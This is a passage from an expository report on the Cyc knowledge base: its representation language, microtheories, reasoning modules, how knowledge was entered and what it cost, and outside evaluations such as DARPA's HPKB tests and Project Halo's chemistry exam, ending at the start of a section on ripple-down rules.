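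| Lightly trained workers can extend Cyc consistently | How fast they add concepts, and whether they use terms in the same way | Change the training or tools; continued failure could be fatal |
| Cyc will hold a one-volume encyclopedia in about a decade | The number of articles encoded | Accept a near miss; otherwise replan |
| Analogies will help people add knowledge and help programs out of difficulty | How often, and how usefully, they do so | Rethink how analogy works |
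| Expert systems connected to Cyc will perform better | The gain in their performance | Wait until Cyc is larger, or rebuild those systems inside it |

The prediction about new common-sense entries is the easiest to test, because it includes a number and a point at which to check it. The last prediction is the most relevant to brittleness but also the vaguest. Lenat and colleagues did not say how large the gain should be, and both of their responses to failure would let the project continue. Their example of the doctor's question suggests a stricter test. Experimenters could give Cyc a new rule, record the exceptions it proposed, and check whether they included the ones that later led to wrong answers.

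## How did Cyc's builders keep millions of assertions in order?

Lenat and colleagues' 1985 plan for Cyc assumed that researchers already knew how to represent knowledge. By 1995 the group had replaced its language for representing knowledge, given up numerical certainties and divided the knowledge base into hundreds of separate contexts. These changes let Cyc hold kinds of knowledge that the first version could not, but a reader had to look up more to be sure what a single assertion meant.

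### From frames to logic

Cyc began with frames, which are records with labelled slots. A frame for Texas might have a slot for the capital, filled with Austin. Frames work well for facts that link two things, but Lenat (1995), in *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, listed statements that had not fitted, including the statement that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio and the statement that every married person married someone. Frames were also awkward for statements about other statements, such as the statement that an expert entered most of the rules about meningitis in 1975.

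By the late 1980s the group was writing in CycL, a language based on formal logic in which an author has to settle points that English leaves open. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) compares "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The two sentences have the same form in English, and people use common sense to work out that all Swedes share a king but not a mother. In CycL the author has to write them differently.

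A short CycL statement looks like this one, from Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*:

`(arg2Isa biologicalMother FemaleAnimal)`

It means that the second item in any statement about biological mothers must be a female animal. Another comes from Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*:

`(relationAllExists ingredients Croissant Flour)`

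The Cyc entry for "every croissant contains flour" looks like a simple fact, but it is shorthand for the rule that if something is a croissant, then it contains flour. Cyc's builders call every entry an assertion, whether it is a fact or a rule.

The English names make CycL look easier than it is. The comment attached to `SocialGathering` excludes people waiting for a lift, because nobody expects them to talk to one another, and a reader might not guess this from the name. The order of the items in an assertion also matters. Matuszek and colleagues define `(catalyst R X)` to mean that reaction R has substance X as its catalyst, with the substance second, but just below they explain an assertion about chlorophyll as though the substance came first.

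Cyc's own staff can misread CycL at first sight. The language model GPT-3 once produced a CycL translation of a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. Lenat and Marcus recall that the translation amazed the team, who briefly thought it was nearly correct, although it represented the date as touching the object.

### Defaults and arguments

Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default. For example, teachers mostly sit, but gym teachers are an exception, and even a gym teacher may sit while recovering from an illness.

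In the early years every assertion also had a certainty factor, as MYCIN's rules did. In the 1995 article Lenat describes this as a trap familiar to builders of expert systems. An author who wants one rule to slightly outrank another ends up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place. With dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, nobody could manage the result. The group dropped the numbers except where it had real statistics, and instead let authors state directly that one assertion was less likely to hold than another.

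To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer, then applies rules about which arguments to prefer. Lenat and Marcus imagine Fred, a Spaniard who lives in the city of Vitoria. Suppose most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc then has one argument that Fred speaks mainly Spanish at home and another that he speaks mainly Basque, plus a weak argument against Basque because few people anywhere speak it. It chooses Basque because the argument about residents of Vitoria is more specific than the one about Spaniards.

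A person can follow this reasoning more easily than a sum of certainty factors, but the answer still depends on what else Cyc contains. The answer for Fred is Spanish until someone enters the assertion about Vitoria, and then it becomes Basque, even though nobody has changed the assertion about Spaniards. R1 carried the same risk because it preferred the more specific rule.

Chains of defaults also become less reliable as they get longer. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and they warn that such a chain can lead to an error when each step is only usually true. If each of a hundred steps independently held 99% of the time, all of them would hold only about 37% of the time. Real arguments should do better, because many of their steps are definitions that never fail. Still, someone checking a long trace could find every step reasonable even though the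 conclusion was wrong.

### Two assertions that conflict

At first all of Cyc's assertions shared a single pool, so authors had to word each one to hold as widely as possible. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, recalls that fitting every fact and rule into the same "flat" world became increasingly difficult. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 "rules", its builders divided it into contexts, which they also called microtheories. Cycorp's *Microtheory* defines a microtheory as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. An outside review, *Microtheories*, notes that microtheories came relatively late, when Cyc already had many assertions.

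The 1995 article illustrates why Cyc needed them with two assertions, that you can usually see people's noses and that you cannot see anything. Suppose Ann and Ben are in a cellar when the light fails. If both assertions were in one pool, Cyc could produce an argument that Ann can see Ben's nose and another that she can't, and the wording of the assertions wouldn't show which one applied.

Microtheories remove the conflict. The assertion about noses goes into an everyday context, which assumes that people can see, are more or less healthy, and have enough light. The other goes into a context for total darkness. If Cyc uses an assertion outside its own context, it has to add as a condition any assumption that the new context does not share, a step the builders called lifting. In the cellar, the lifted assertion becomes roughly "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses." There isn't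 enough light, so the assertion has no effect.

To interpret either assertion, a person now has to know which microtheory it is in and what that microtheory assumes. Anyone who reads "you cannot see anything" by itself will realise that something is missing, but the gap is harder to notice in other assertions. Lenat describes a microtheory for infantry combat that assumes people are male unless stated otherwise and contains a rule that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. In a military context without that assumption, the rule would have to say "almost every man over 30". If the context were not military either, it would have to say "almost every male infantry soldier over 30".

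Microtheories also inherit from one another. The microtheory for Canadian professional hockey is a special case of those for Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period since 1900 and the real world, so an assertion in it may depend on the assumptions of all five. The same CycL sentence can appear in several microtheories, and Cycorp treats each appearance as a separate assertion because it can mean something different in each.

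### The assumptions nobody wrote down

Microtheories save authors from repeating assumptions. Lenat listed more than 20 assumptions behind the rule that you should carry an umbrella if it is raining outside. They include that the person is not a baby, has a free hand and is about to go outdoors, that the wind is not a hurricane, and that umbrellas have been invented. Attaching all of these to every rule about rain would be impractical. If the microtheory holds them, each rule can stay short.

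However, Lenat admitted that the builders rarely wrote the assumptions down. Lifting took so much computing that Cyc allowed only trivial cases of it, so a careful list of assumptions brought little immediate benefit. He also doubted that anyone could complete such a list, and compared the feeling of having found every assumption to a programmer's belief in having found the last bug. The builders usually discovered a missing assumption when Cyc gave a wrong answer. Until then, anyone who wanted to know what a microtheory assumed might have only an informal comment to read, or have to ask its author.

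Choosing a microtheory for each assertion also caused trouble. Suppose one person enters "the Austin office is shut on Friday" in a microtheory about offices, and another enters "couriers can't deliver to a shut office" in a microtheory about deliveries. If someone working in a third microtheory asks whether a parcel will reach the office on Friday, Cyc won't find the answer unless it can bring both assertions into that microtheory, however correct and clear they are. Lenat reports that careless placement led to wrong answers and unused knowledge, which took a lot of debugging. But looking for the right place distracted people from the knowledge they were entering. Some ignored the divisions and put large files of assertions into one very general microtheory, which recreated the flat knowledge base that microtheories were meant to replace.

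By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts. Lenat proposed to describe each one by its position on twelve scales, including time, place, culture, topic and level of detail. An author would set these with sliders and buttons, and would have to consider, for example, which period an assertion applied to. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus counted about 10,000 named contexts. Cyc can also build others as needed, for example by combining two existing ones.

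With contexts, the builders no longer had to make the whole of Cyc consistent. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) presents this as an advantage in a section headed "Embracing Inconsistency in the Knowledge Base".

### What people write and what the machine uses

Cyc's builders separated what the system contains from how it reasons. People read and write CycL at what the builders call the epistemological level. The heuristic level holds the same knowledge in other forms, along with special-purpose programs called modules that reason with those forms.

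The second level exists because general reasoning in such an expressive language is extremely slow. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, for example, a general theorem prover, which works only by combining assertions according to the rules of logic, might have to follow dozens of links from one location to the next. One of Cyc's modules works out all such chains in advance and stores the results, so Cyc can look up the answer in a single step. Another module applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations. At each stage of a problem, Cyc uses the most efficient module that can make progress, until it has an answer or runs out of time.

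Cyc's general theorem prover was supposed to be a last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat says it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team quietly switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This makes Cyc's behaviour harder to predict from its assertions. Cyc might never reach a conclusion that follows logically from them, because its answers also depend on which modules exist and how long they may run. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the group had given up completeness of inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency.

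Cyc does better on traceability, at least for the conclusions it reaches. According to Lenat and Marcus, it records every step of each argument for and against a conclusion, and the source of every fact and rule used. It can also put the steps into "somewhat stilted but readable" English, using templates much as MYCIN did. In one of their examples, Cyc argues that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, because a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and happy people smile. Anyone can follow this argument and find its weak points.

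When a person or program enters an assertion directly, Cycorp also records who entered it and when, so a maintainer knows whom to ask about it. The record does not include the author's reasons, which Davis's TEIRESIAS did prompt authors to supply. Other assertions are added by inference, and some are both entered and inferred, so an assertion may remain after a person's entry is withdrawn.

A trace is harder to check when a module has supplied one of the steps. A person can still compare the stored answer about Austin with the ordinary assertions about location, or test a solution to a quadratic equation by substituting it back in. But with a more specialised algorithm, the trace may show only a result and the name of the program that produced it. To check that result, the person has to read the code or trust whoever wrote it. The software also has to update all the extra copies whenever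 an author changes an assertion. If it misses one, the text that people read will differ from what the machine uses.

Cyc's builders used traces of its reasoning to develop the system, as MYCIN's team had. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the builders showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how the experts avoided so many steps. They often turned the answer into a new module. Readable traces could therefore lead the builders to rely more on code and less on assertions that outsiders could inspect.

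### Entering and checking an assertion

Cyc's staff looked for common sense that Cyc lacked by reading random pieces of text and finding places where the writer had relied on the reader to fill something in. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Because readers know that horses have heads and barns have roofs, they understand "its" to mean the horse's, but would understand it to mean the barn's if "roof" replaced "head".

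The staff member would then make each statement as general as possible while keeping it true by default. "Horses have heads" might become "animals have heads". A tool helped by moving up Cyc's ontology one level at a time. In one case, it helped generalize the statement that different horses don't share a leg to say that different physical objects don't share physical parts. Generalizing further would have been a mistake, since different objects often share an owner or a country of origin.

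General assertions kept Cyc much smaller. Its builders could have entered about a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons". Instead they stated once that different professions rarely overlap, and added about a thousand exceptions, such as that surgeons are doctors. They preferred fewer assertions but accepted occasional redundancy because they wanted to build Cyc quickly. General assertions leave a person far less to read, and one correction can fix many conclusions. But they also apply to cases their author never considered. For example, a rule that different physical objects share no parts would be wrong about two semi-detached houses, which share a wall, so someone has to notice such cases and enter exceptions.

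Another tool warned the author if a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one. Lenat and Marcus welcomed these warnings, which usually showed that the two assertions belonged in different contexts, such as different years. They wrote in 2023 that staff checked every assertion by hand for correctness, generality and placement before adding it. In 1998 Lenat described a looser practice, in which people prepared a big file of assertions and put them all in one general context. He wanted to return to the original method of entering assertions one at a time, with Cyc pointing out omissions and contradictions as they did so. The 2023 account may describe a later improvement or the standard that staff were meant to meet.

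Cyc could also reject some absurd statements automatically. The restriction on biological mothers rules out the claim that Julia gave birth to a prime number. Cyc also contains the assertion that no animal is a manufactured product, so it would reject the claim that Michael Witbrock, one of its developers, was a piece of lawn furniture. These checks would miss the many false statements that make sense, such as a wrong date for a real terrorist attack. In one project, lightly trained people, some of them volunteers, filled in forms about terrorist attacks and entered half a million assertions at an average of 96 an hour. Witbrock and colleagues write that the effort to collect knowledge about terrorism produced tens of thousands of useful assertions and also many incorrect ones.

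### Who could write a rule?

The 1985 plan relied on lightly trained workers to enter most of Cyc's knowledge, and Lenat's group had warned that continued failure to achieve this could be fatal. Twenty years later, Witbrock and colleagues reported that people with little training could enter facts through simple forms but had trouble with even a general statement such as "croissants contain flour". Without coaching, they tended to confuse croissants in general with a particular croissant. They did better when a tool searched web pages for possible ingredients or products and let them choose. Reviewers using the tool checked 609 suggestions an hour and accepted 414 as true.

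Complex rules were much harder to write. Experts produced about three an hour in experiments, and tools for untrained people were mostly slower and fairly ineffective. Witbrock and colleagues thought formal reasoning did not match the way people think about their own reasoning, so they tried having a program propose rules based on the facts in Cyc. A reviewer could judge about 20 of these an hour, of which 7.5% were correct and another 35% needed only minor editing. This gave about 8.5 usable rules an hour, not counting editing time.

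The trial also showed that reviewers found rules difficult to understand in the abstract. They asked for a concrete example whenever the tool offered one. The staff had been writing and judging rules for years, but their standards for a good rule were largely unwritten, and the team had to spell them out before reviewers gave consistent results. A good rule had to be general enough but not too general, and had to predict new cases correctly.

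Lenat and Marcus report that experiments with larger teams generally reduced total output, because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer. MYCIN's group had reached a similar conclusion when it put one person in charge of keeping a knowledge base consistent. Cyc was far too big for one person to oversee, and its builders settled for a team of about 50.

### How big it was and what it cost

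The most useful dated figures come from Cyc's builders. In the table, the 1989 figures are from Lenat's 1998 paper, except for the number of modules, which is from Lenat and Marcus. The 1995 figures are from Lenat's article of that year. Witbrock and colleagues counted the assertions and modules in mid-2004, and Matuszek and colleagues gave the amount of work in 2006. All the 2023 figures are from Lenat and Marcus.

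| Date | Assertions | Contexts | Reasoning modules | Person-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | More than 100,000 "rules" | Hundreds | 20 | Not stated |
| 1995 | About 1 million, written by hand | Hundreds | Not stated | 100 |
| 2004–2006 | More than 2.2 million | Not stated | More than 700 | About 900 |
| 2023 | Tens of millions, written by hand | About 10,000 with names | More than 1,100 | 2,000 |

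The assertion counts measure different things. Lenat put "rules" in quotation marks for 1989, in a passage that mentions both facts and rules. The 1995 figure excludes millions more statements that Cyc had inferred and stored. The 2004 total explicitly combines facts and rules, while Lenat and Marcus write that almost all of the tens of millions of assertions in 2023 were general rules of thumb. The assertion about croissants could reasonably count as a fact or a rule. In 1995 Lenat called the exact number a "red herring", because an author could express the same knowledge about professions in a thousand assertions or a million.

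A rough calculation suggests that most of the assertions were simpler than the rules in Witbrock's experiments. At 2,000 hours a year, 2,000 person-years is 4 million hours. To produce even 20 million assertions in that time, everyone on the project, including the programmers, would have had to average five an hour, while experts writing complex rules managed about three an hour.

The person-year figures raise a similar question. Lenat and Marcus describe four decades of work by about 50 people, which fits their total of 2,000 person-years. At that rate, the first decade would have taken about 500 person-years, but the figure for 1995 is 100. Either the team was much smaller in its early years or the 1995 figure covered only part of the work.

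Cycorp puts the cost of the first decade of research and development at $100 million. Divided by 100 person-years, that comes to $1 million per person-year, far too much for salaries alone. The money probably covered staff and equipment that the count of person-years left out.

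## What did outsiders find when they tested or used Cyc?

Most of what is publicly known about Cyc comes from people who worked on it. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to put questions to the system directly, in a short session in 1994. According to Stanford Magazine, he thought Cyc's knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed for them. As an example of the high expectations for Cyc, the magazine mentions a future word processor that would notice when a writer had promised to discuss three topics and covered only two.

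*CYC: Building HAL*, an account of the project on a University of New Mexico website, is a little more favorable. It says Pratt found Cyc very impressive as an experiment in artificial intelligence, but somewhat unstable and far less mature than he had been led to expect.

Pratt also called for more objective measures of Cyc's progress, which people later debated in the mailing list thread *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*. One participant defends Cyc as probably much further along than any rival, and suggests that Pratt create better measures himself if he thinks them so important. Another replies that what matters is whether Cyc is far enough along to be useful, and that in 1994, with half a million rules, it clearly was not. The second participant thought Pratt was politely telling Lenat to stop making claims he could not back up.

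Both had a point. A visitor's questions can show that Cyc lacks some ordinary fact, but a short session gives little idea of how much else is missing or whether another system would have done better. To find that out, testers have to put the same new questions to several systems and mark the answers by fixed rules, as two later projects did.

### An invented crisis in the Persian Gulf

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, spent $34 million on a three-year programme called High-Performance Knowledge Bases, which ended in 1999. It wanted developers to build very large knowledge bases quickly, mostly from existing parts. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) reports the tests from the programme's first year.

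Two teams built systems to answer an intelligence analyst's questions. The company Teknowledge led one team, which included Cycorp and built its system around Cyc. The contractor SAIC led the other, which linked several smaller knowledge bases and reasoning programs and took part of its general vocabulary from Cyc. Although Cycorp competed, other organisations set the questions and marked the answers.

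The questions were about an invented conflict between Saudi Arabia and Iran that ended with the Strait of Hormuz closed to international shipping. One question was what risks Iran would face in closing the strait. An acceptable answer was economic sanctions, because the closure would break an international norm on freedom of the seas and harm many states. The testers generated the questions from templates that could produce billions of variations, so neither team could prepare an answer to each one.

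In June 1998 the systems answered seven batches of about 110 questions. Graders gave each answer from 0 to 3 points for correctness, for the quality of its explanation, for its sources and for how well the system had represented the question. After the first new batch, the teams had four days to improve their systems before trying the same questions again. The testers then gave them a batch of similar questions to see whether the improvements were general. Later the testers changed the scenario and repeated the process.

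Both systems improved within the four days, and most of the gain carried over to the similar questions. The Cyc-based system answered more questions and got more completely right in total, but the two had similar accuracy on the questions they answered. Before the change of scenario, each got a perfect mark for correctness on about 60% to 70% of its answers. Afterwards, the Cyc-based system led by about ten percentage points.

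The graders' marks for explanations and sources were less favourable. Cohen and colleagues also took the lowest of the four marks for each answer, because a user might reject an answer that failed on any one of them. Neither system did very well by this measure, but the Cyc-based system scored 2 or 3 about twice as often as its rival. An analyst could therefore get a correct conclusion whose explanation or source was too weak to rely on.

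It is hard to say how much of the lead came from knowledge already in Cyc, which then held just under a million assertions. Cycorp and Teknowledge added about 80,000 assertions and 8,000 concepts for this one problem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores show little about the integrated systems, and even less about the separate technologies inside them.

A military engineering problem gives a clearer example of Cyc's existing knowledge being reused. The systems had to predict how an army would repair or get around a bombed bridge or a blocked tunnel. Teknowledge wrote one rule that to use something as a device, you must have control over it. The rule covered an armoured vehicle clearing rubble, a plough clearing mines and a bulldozer cutting into a river bank, because Cyc already classed all these jobs as events that change the state of something. Lenat had promised that general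 assertions would save people from writing many specific ones in this way.

Graders judged systems from the University of Southern California and George Mason University to be working at an expert level. Teknowledge's system, which used Cyc, was not the best at the task. It attempted fewer problems than the Southern California group's system, and the quality of its answers varied. A University of Edinburgh group, which also built its planner inside Cyc, answered only a few problems but did well on those. The ranking is rough because only the Southern California group attempted every problem, while the others could choose the ones that suited them.

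### How much of Cyc another team reused

SRI International, a California research institute on the SAIC team, recorded what it took from Cyc over two years. Its staff describe the work in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) and *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000). They began with about 3,000 very general terms, mostly derived from Cyc, and 16,434 assertions that defined and connected them.

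Converting these into SRI's own format was easy, but the engineers had to understand what the vocabulary contained and how it was organised before they could build on it. Cycorp's documentation included glossaries arranged by subject and a search tool that matched ordinary English words to Cyc concepts. SRI also used its own graphical browser to see how the terms were related, and kept using it to find the right place for each new concept. With this help, the engineers understood the top of Cyc's ontology well enough to extend it.

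One test question was whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the fall of the Shah. Cyc's vocabulary had no term for a ballistic missile, so the engineers added one under the existing class of weapons. They treated "launch" as an attack, which they placed under an existing class of hostile actions. They had to add only these specific terms, because Cyc already had relations for who performs an action and what device they use, and terms for saying that one thing happens after another. The engineers could then state the question as a search for an attack that Iran performed, with a ballistic missile, after the Shah's reign.

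SRI's engineers wanted only some of the 16,434 assertions, so they wrote a procedure that started from the terms they needed and extracted everything in the vocabulary relevant to them. The first extract had 446 assertions and the last had 2,544. Nobody at SRI had to understand or agree with the rest, which Chaudhri and colleagues compare to compiled code that a person can rely on without looking at it.

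The engineers then measured what proportion of the finished system came from each source.

| Source | Share of the named terms needed to build the final knowledge base | Share of the assertions used to answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| General vocabulary derived from Cyc | 16% | 8% |
| SRI's own knowledge base just before the final evaluation | 62% | 71% |

Cyc's contribution was uneven. According to Chaudhri and colleagues, it supplied every term they needed for time and for paths such as pipelines. For space, it had "borders with" but not "eastern" or "western". It also lacked many of the terms for actions and interests. *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues, 1999), an earlier study of reuse across the programme, likewise found that some kinds of existing knowledge helped more than others.

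The 8% figure does not measure the value of Cyc's common sense, because SRI used none of its if-then rules. The general vocabulary had no such rules. A larger portion of Cyc that Cycorp gave the participants did contain them, but SRI left them for future work because it expected differences in representation to cause more trouble with rules than with a list of classes. The engineers also admitted that people who write knowledge bases prefer their own way of representing things to someone else's, even when the difference does not benefit the system.

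One example arose when the SAIC team merged its members' work. SRI and a group at Stanford had both represented one party supporting another, for instance by backing a terrorist attack. One solution created a class of events called "supporting a terrorist attack", while the other gave every action a slot for whatever it supported. Both are easy to read, but a program that looks for one form will miss facts recorded in the other. The two groups had to meet to choose one.

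Andersen, Peterson and Engel, who were building a tool for generating databases, also used Cyc's vocabulary without its reasoning. They chose Cyc as their ontology because it was large and broad. They ran the databases on a different logic system, partly because Cyc lacked the safeguards that industrial database software provides, and partly because they thought its inference engine was unsuitable for answering database queries.

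### A chemistry examination

DARPA later funded tools for entering knowledge more easily. Cycorp built one called KRAKEN, which went through three annual evaluations. One test in that programme covered about ten pages of a biology textbook, but its organisers had to write their own questions. Project Halo used an established examination, and its graders marked explanations separately from answers.

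Halo was a project of Vulcan, a company founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The project's long-term aim was a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions about much of science and explain the answers to students and researchers. In 2002 Vulcan began a six-month pilot with three teams, from SRI, Cycorp and Ontoprise. Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a textbook for Advanced Placement chemistry, an American school course at first-year university level. Vulcan picked chemistry partly because the chosen chapters did not depend on diagrams or on reasoning under uncertainty.

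The teams then received 100 new questions. Fifty were multiple choice, 25 mostly asked for calculations, and 25 asked for explanations in words, some of which went slightly beyond the syllabus. The systems could not read English, so the teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their own formal languages. A committee checked that no translation left out or added anything that would help a student who could read both versions. Vulcan's staff ran the systems on locked servers, and three chemistry professors marked the results. The questions had 168 parts, each worth up to one point for correctness and one for the explanation.

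| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing knowledge it used | Its own library of general concepts | None | About 14,000 concepts from Cyc |
| Who encoded the chemistry | Knowledge engineers with four chemists | Knowledge engineers | Knowledge engineers |
| How it produced explanations | Text written by hand for important rules | Handwritten templates, applied in a second run | English generated automatically from the proof |
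| Correct on multiple choice | About 70% | About 70% | Slightly above 50% |
| Time to complete the examination | 5 hours | 2 hours | More than 12 hours |

All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the professors gave each system more than 40% for correctness overall, roughly a 3 on the course's five-point scale and close to the human average of 2.82. SRI finished slightly ahead of Ontoprise, and Ontoprise slightly ahead of Cycorp.

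Part of Cycorp's shortfall came from how its system answered multiple-choice questions. If it could not prove one option right, it tried to prove the others wrong. It sometimes ended up giving more than one answer, which received no credit. On the calculation questions, where this didn't matter, Cycorp did slightly better than the other two.

SRI did markedly better than Cycorp on the questions that called for explanations in words. This surprised the organisers, because some of those questions required a little common sense and should have suited Cyc best. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of either rival's, but the team could not demonstrate any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. Its size helped explain why the system was slow. When the teams improved their programs after the examination and ran them again, Ontoprise's took 9 minutes, SRI's took 30 minutes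 and Cycorp's took about 27 hours.

This is relevant to Lenat's 1985 prediction that expert systems connected to Cyc would perform better, but one school subject is a narrow test of that prediction. Vulcan deliberately chose material that required little outside knowledge, and Cycorp's team may have failed to make good use of the knowledge Cyc already had.

### Sixteen pages for one answer

All the systems scored lower for their explanations than for their answers, partly because a system that gave no answer had nothing to explain, and wrong answers rarely came with convincing reasons. The three professors marked explanations very differently, but they all judged SRI's the best and found Cycorp's English the hardest to understand.

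Cycorp's system produced an explanation for every question it got right, and outsiders rarely found a mistake in one. But the explanations were too long, with some running to more than 16 pages. One professor noted that the calculations were "correct but once again buried", and another comment read "not well focused". A professor marking one of the systems wrote that no question in the examination needed more than half a page of reasoning.

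Cyc's explanations were long because of one of its strengths: it could already put any step of a proof into English, however minor. SRI and Ontoprise had to write text for each rule they wanted to mention, so they decided in advance what was worth saying. Cycorp instead had to filter out what wasn't, and four months was too short to do it well. When a question involved an equation, the system went through the arithmetic one operation at a time, with the principle of chemistry somewhere in the middle.

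An explanation from Ontoprise shows what the professors were looking for. The question was how strongly an acid breaks up in water, given that a solution of 0.2 moles per litre has a pH of 3. The explanation begins with the equation, which multiplies the concentrations of the two products and divides the result by the concentration of the acid. It then states that the two products have the same concentration for this kind of acid. A pH of 3 means a concentration of 0.001, so the answer is 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2, or 0.000005. A student could check this in a minute. A full trace would contain the same steps, plus everything else the program had to establish, such as what kind of substance an acid is.

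SRI's method was even simpler. For each important rule, an engineer wrote one piece of text to print when the program began to use the rule, another to print when the rule succeeded, and a list of other facts to explain in between. SRI's team already knew from experience with expert systems that most users cannot understand a bare trace. Its chemists also checked that the explanations made sense.

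Under SRI's method of writing text by hand, someone who changes a rule also has to remember to change its text, or the system will give a clear explanation of a rule it no longer uses. MYCIN's builders had avoided this problem by generating English from the rules themselves. Updating text by hand is manageable with about 150 laws of chemistry, but with Cyc's millions of assertions, automatic English was probably the only practical choice. The organisers thought generated English might eventually scale better than SRI's approach, and they reported that Cycorp had made substantial progress with its filters in later projects.

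Cyc's answers were traceable, but three experts in the subject still had trouble following the traces. The length of R1's traces had suggested that people might struggle with them.

### Why the systems lost marks

After the examination, the organisers and teams tried to identify the cause of every lost point. Many were lost through ordinary errors in the encoded chemistry. An engineer had written something incorrect, overlooked an assumption that chemists make, or stated a fact too generally or too narrowly. SRI had the least trouble with these errors. Its four chemists had condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws before the engineers encoded anything. The other teams later said they would also use chemists if they did it again.

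The teams had also found that careful reading of a textbook does not reveal what a program needs to know. Ontoprise first encoded the chapters without looking at Vulcan's 50 sample questions, and its system could handle only about 30% of them. Its engineers then worked on the gaps until the system could handle about 70%. SRI avoided this stage by starting from the sample questions and working back to the knowledge each one required. Cycorp began with the general principles in the text because it feared fitting its knowledge too closely to the samples, and it later had to rework much of that knowledge.

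All three systems failed on the same few questions. One asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol (a weak acid), whether the result was acceptable, and what might have gone wrong if it was not. The usual formula gives about 7.4, which is alkaline and so can't be right for an acid. The formula leaves out the hydrogen ions that water supplies, which matter when there is so little acid. A program that has the formula can calculate 7.4, but to answer the rest of the question it also needs information about when the formula stops working.

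Another question was how the 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of the formula. Chemistry students learn early on that the small 3 counts oxygen atoms in one molecule, while the other counts molecules. All three knowledge bases contained enough information to work out the difference, but none of the systems had a method for comparing the two uses. Someone who found the relevant facts in the knowledge base could reasonably have expected the system to answer the question.

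The organisers estimated the cost at about $10,000 per page for each team, or roughly $700,000 for 70 pages. They considered this far too high for a Digital Aristotle. In the next phase they wanted scientists to enter knowledge themselves, with little help from knowledge engineers, to reduce the cost and prevent mistakes by people who did not know the subject.

### How much of Cyc could outsiders see?

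Outsiders did not see the whole system in any of these tests. The general vocabulary that SRI used had 16,434 assertions, less than 2% of the number in Cyc at the time. Participants in the DARPA programme also received a larger portion, but not all of Cyc.

For Halo, Cycorp built on OpenCyc, a free version of Cyc that then had about 6,000 concepts. The team had to add 8,000 more from the full system, many of them to produce explanations. A researcher with only OpenCyc could not have reproduced the explanations that the professors found too long. Unusually, Vulcan made all three teams' systems available to download. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

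In *Logic, Math and AI*, Stephen Wolfram, who has spent decades building software for mathematical and factual knowledge, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it. He thinks its main lesson might be that representing the world takes more than logic.

Because so much of Cyc was closed to outsiders, it is as hard to generalise from the poor results as from the good ones. Pratt saw Cyc when it was ten years old, and Halo tested an assembled subset of it on a subject it had not been built for. Cyc may have worked much better for customers whose problems its staff had spent years on. In 2021 Cycorp was still advertising it as an alternative to machine learning, which the company said "can't explain its results". Halo supports that comparison insofar as Cyc could give reasons for its answers. Cycorp's later work may have made those reasons easier for customers to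 follow than they were for the chemists, but most of that work was private.

Secrecy also ruled out a study like Clancey's of MYCIN, which depended on reading the rules closely and questioning the people who wrote them. Outsiders could ask Cyc questions, time its responses and grade its answers, but they could not read most of its assertions to find out why it gave those answers.

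## Which large hand-built knowledge bases stayed maintainable, and how?

People found some other hand-built knowledge bases much easier to change than XCON and Cyc. The builders of these other systems used two methods. Ripple-down rules, which medical laboratories use to comment on test results, limit how much a correction can affect. In AT&T's configurer PROSE and the medical terminology SNOMED CT, a change can affect much more, but a program works out the consequences.

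### The trouble with GARVAN-ES1

GARVAN-ES1 added comments to thyroid test reports in Sydney to help family doctors interpret them. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. Gaines and Compton write in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it had become difficult to maintain by then.

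Digital's stream of new computers can partly explain XCON's growth. But *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) argues that a knowledge base may never stop needing changes, even when its subject is stable. It cites a report by Paul Compton, one of GARVAN-ES1's maintainers, about a system that always needed one more essential change.

Compton and Jansen traced GARVAN-ES1's problems to the way experts explain their decisions. They observed that experts give justifications that vary with the context, and never report how they reached a decision. For example, a gardener asked why a plant's trouble is waterlogged roots and not frost could reasonably answer, "Because it lives indoors." But if a knowledge engineer turns that answer into a general rule, the program will find waterlogged roots in every indoor plant. Compton and Jansen concluded that a system should keep each justification in the context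 in which the expert gave it.

### A correction, step by step

In the basic version of ripple-down rules, each rule can lead to two others, one to try if its conditions hold and one to try if they don't. The program follows these links and gives the conclusion of the last rule whose conditions held. To correct a mistake, the expert adds a new rule at the end of the path that led to it, without editing or deleting any existing rule.

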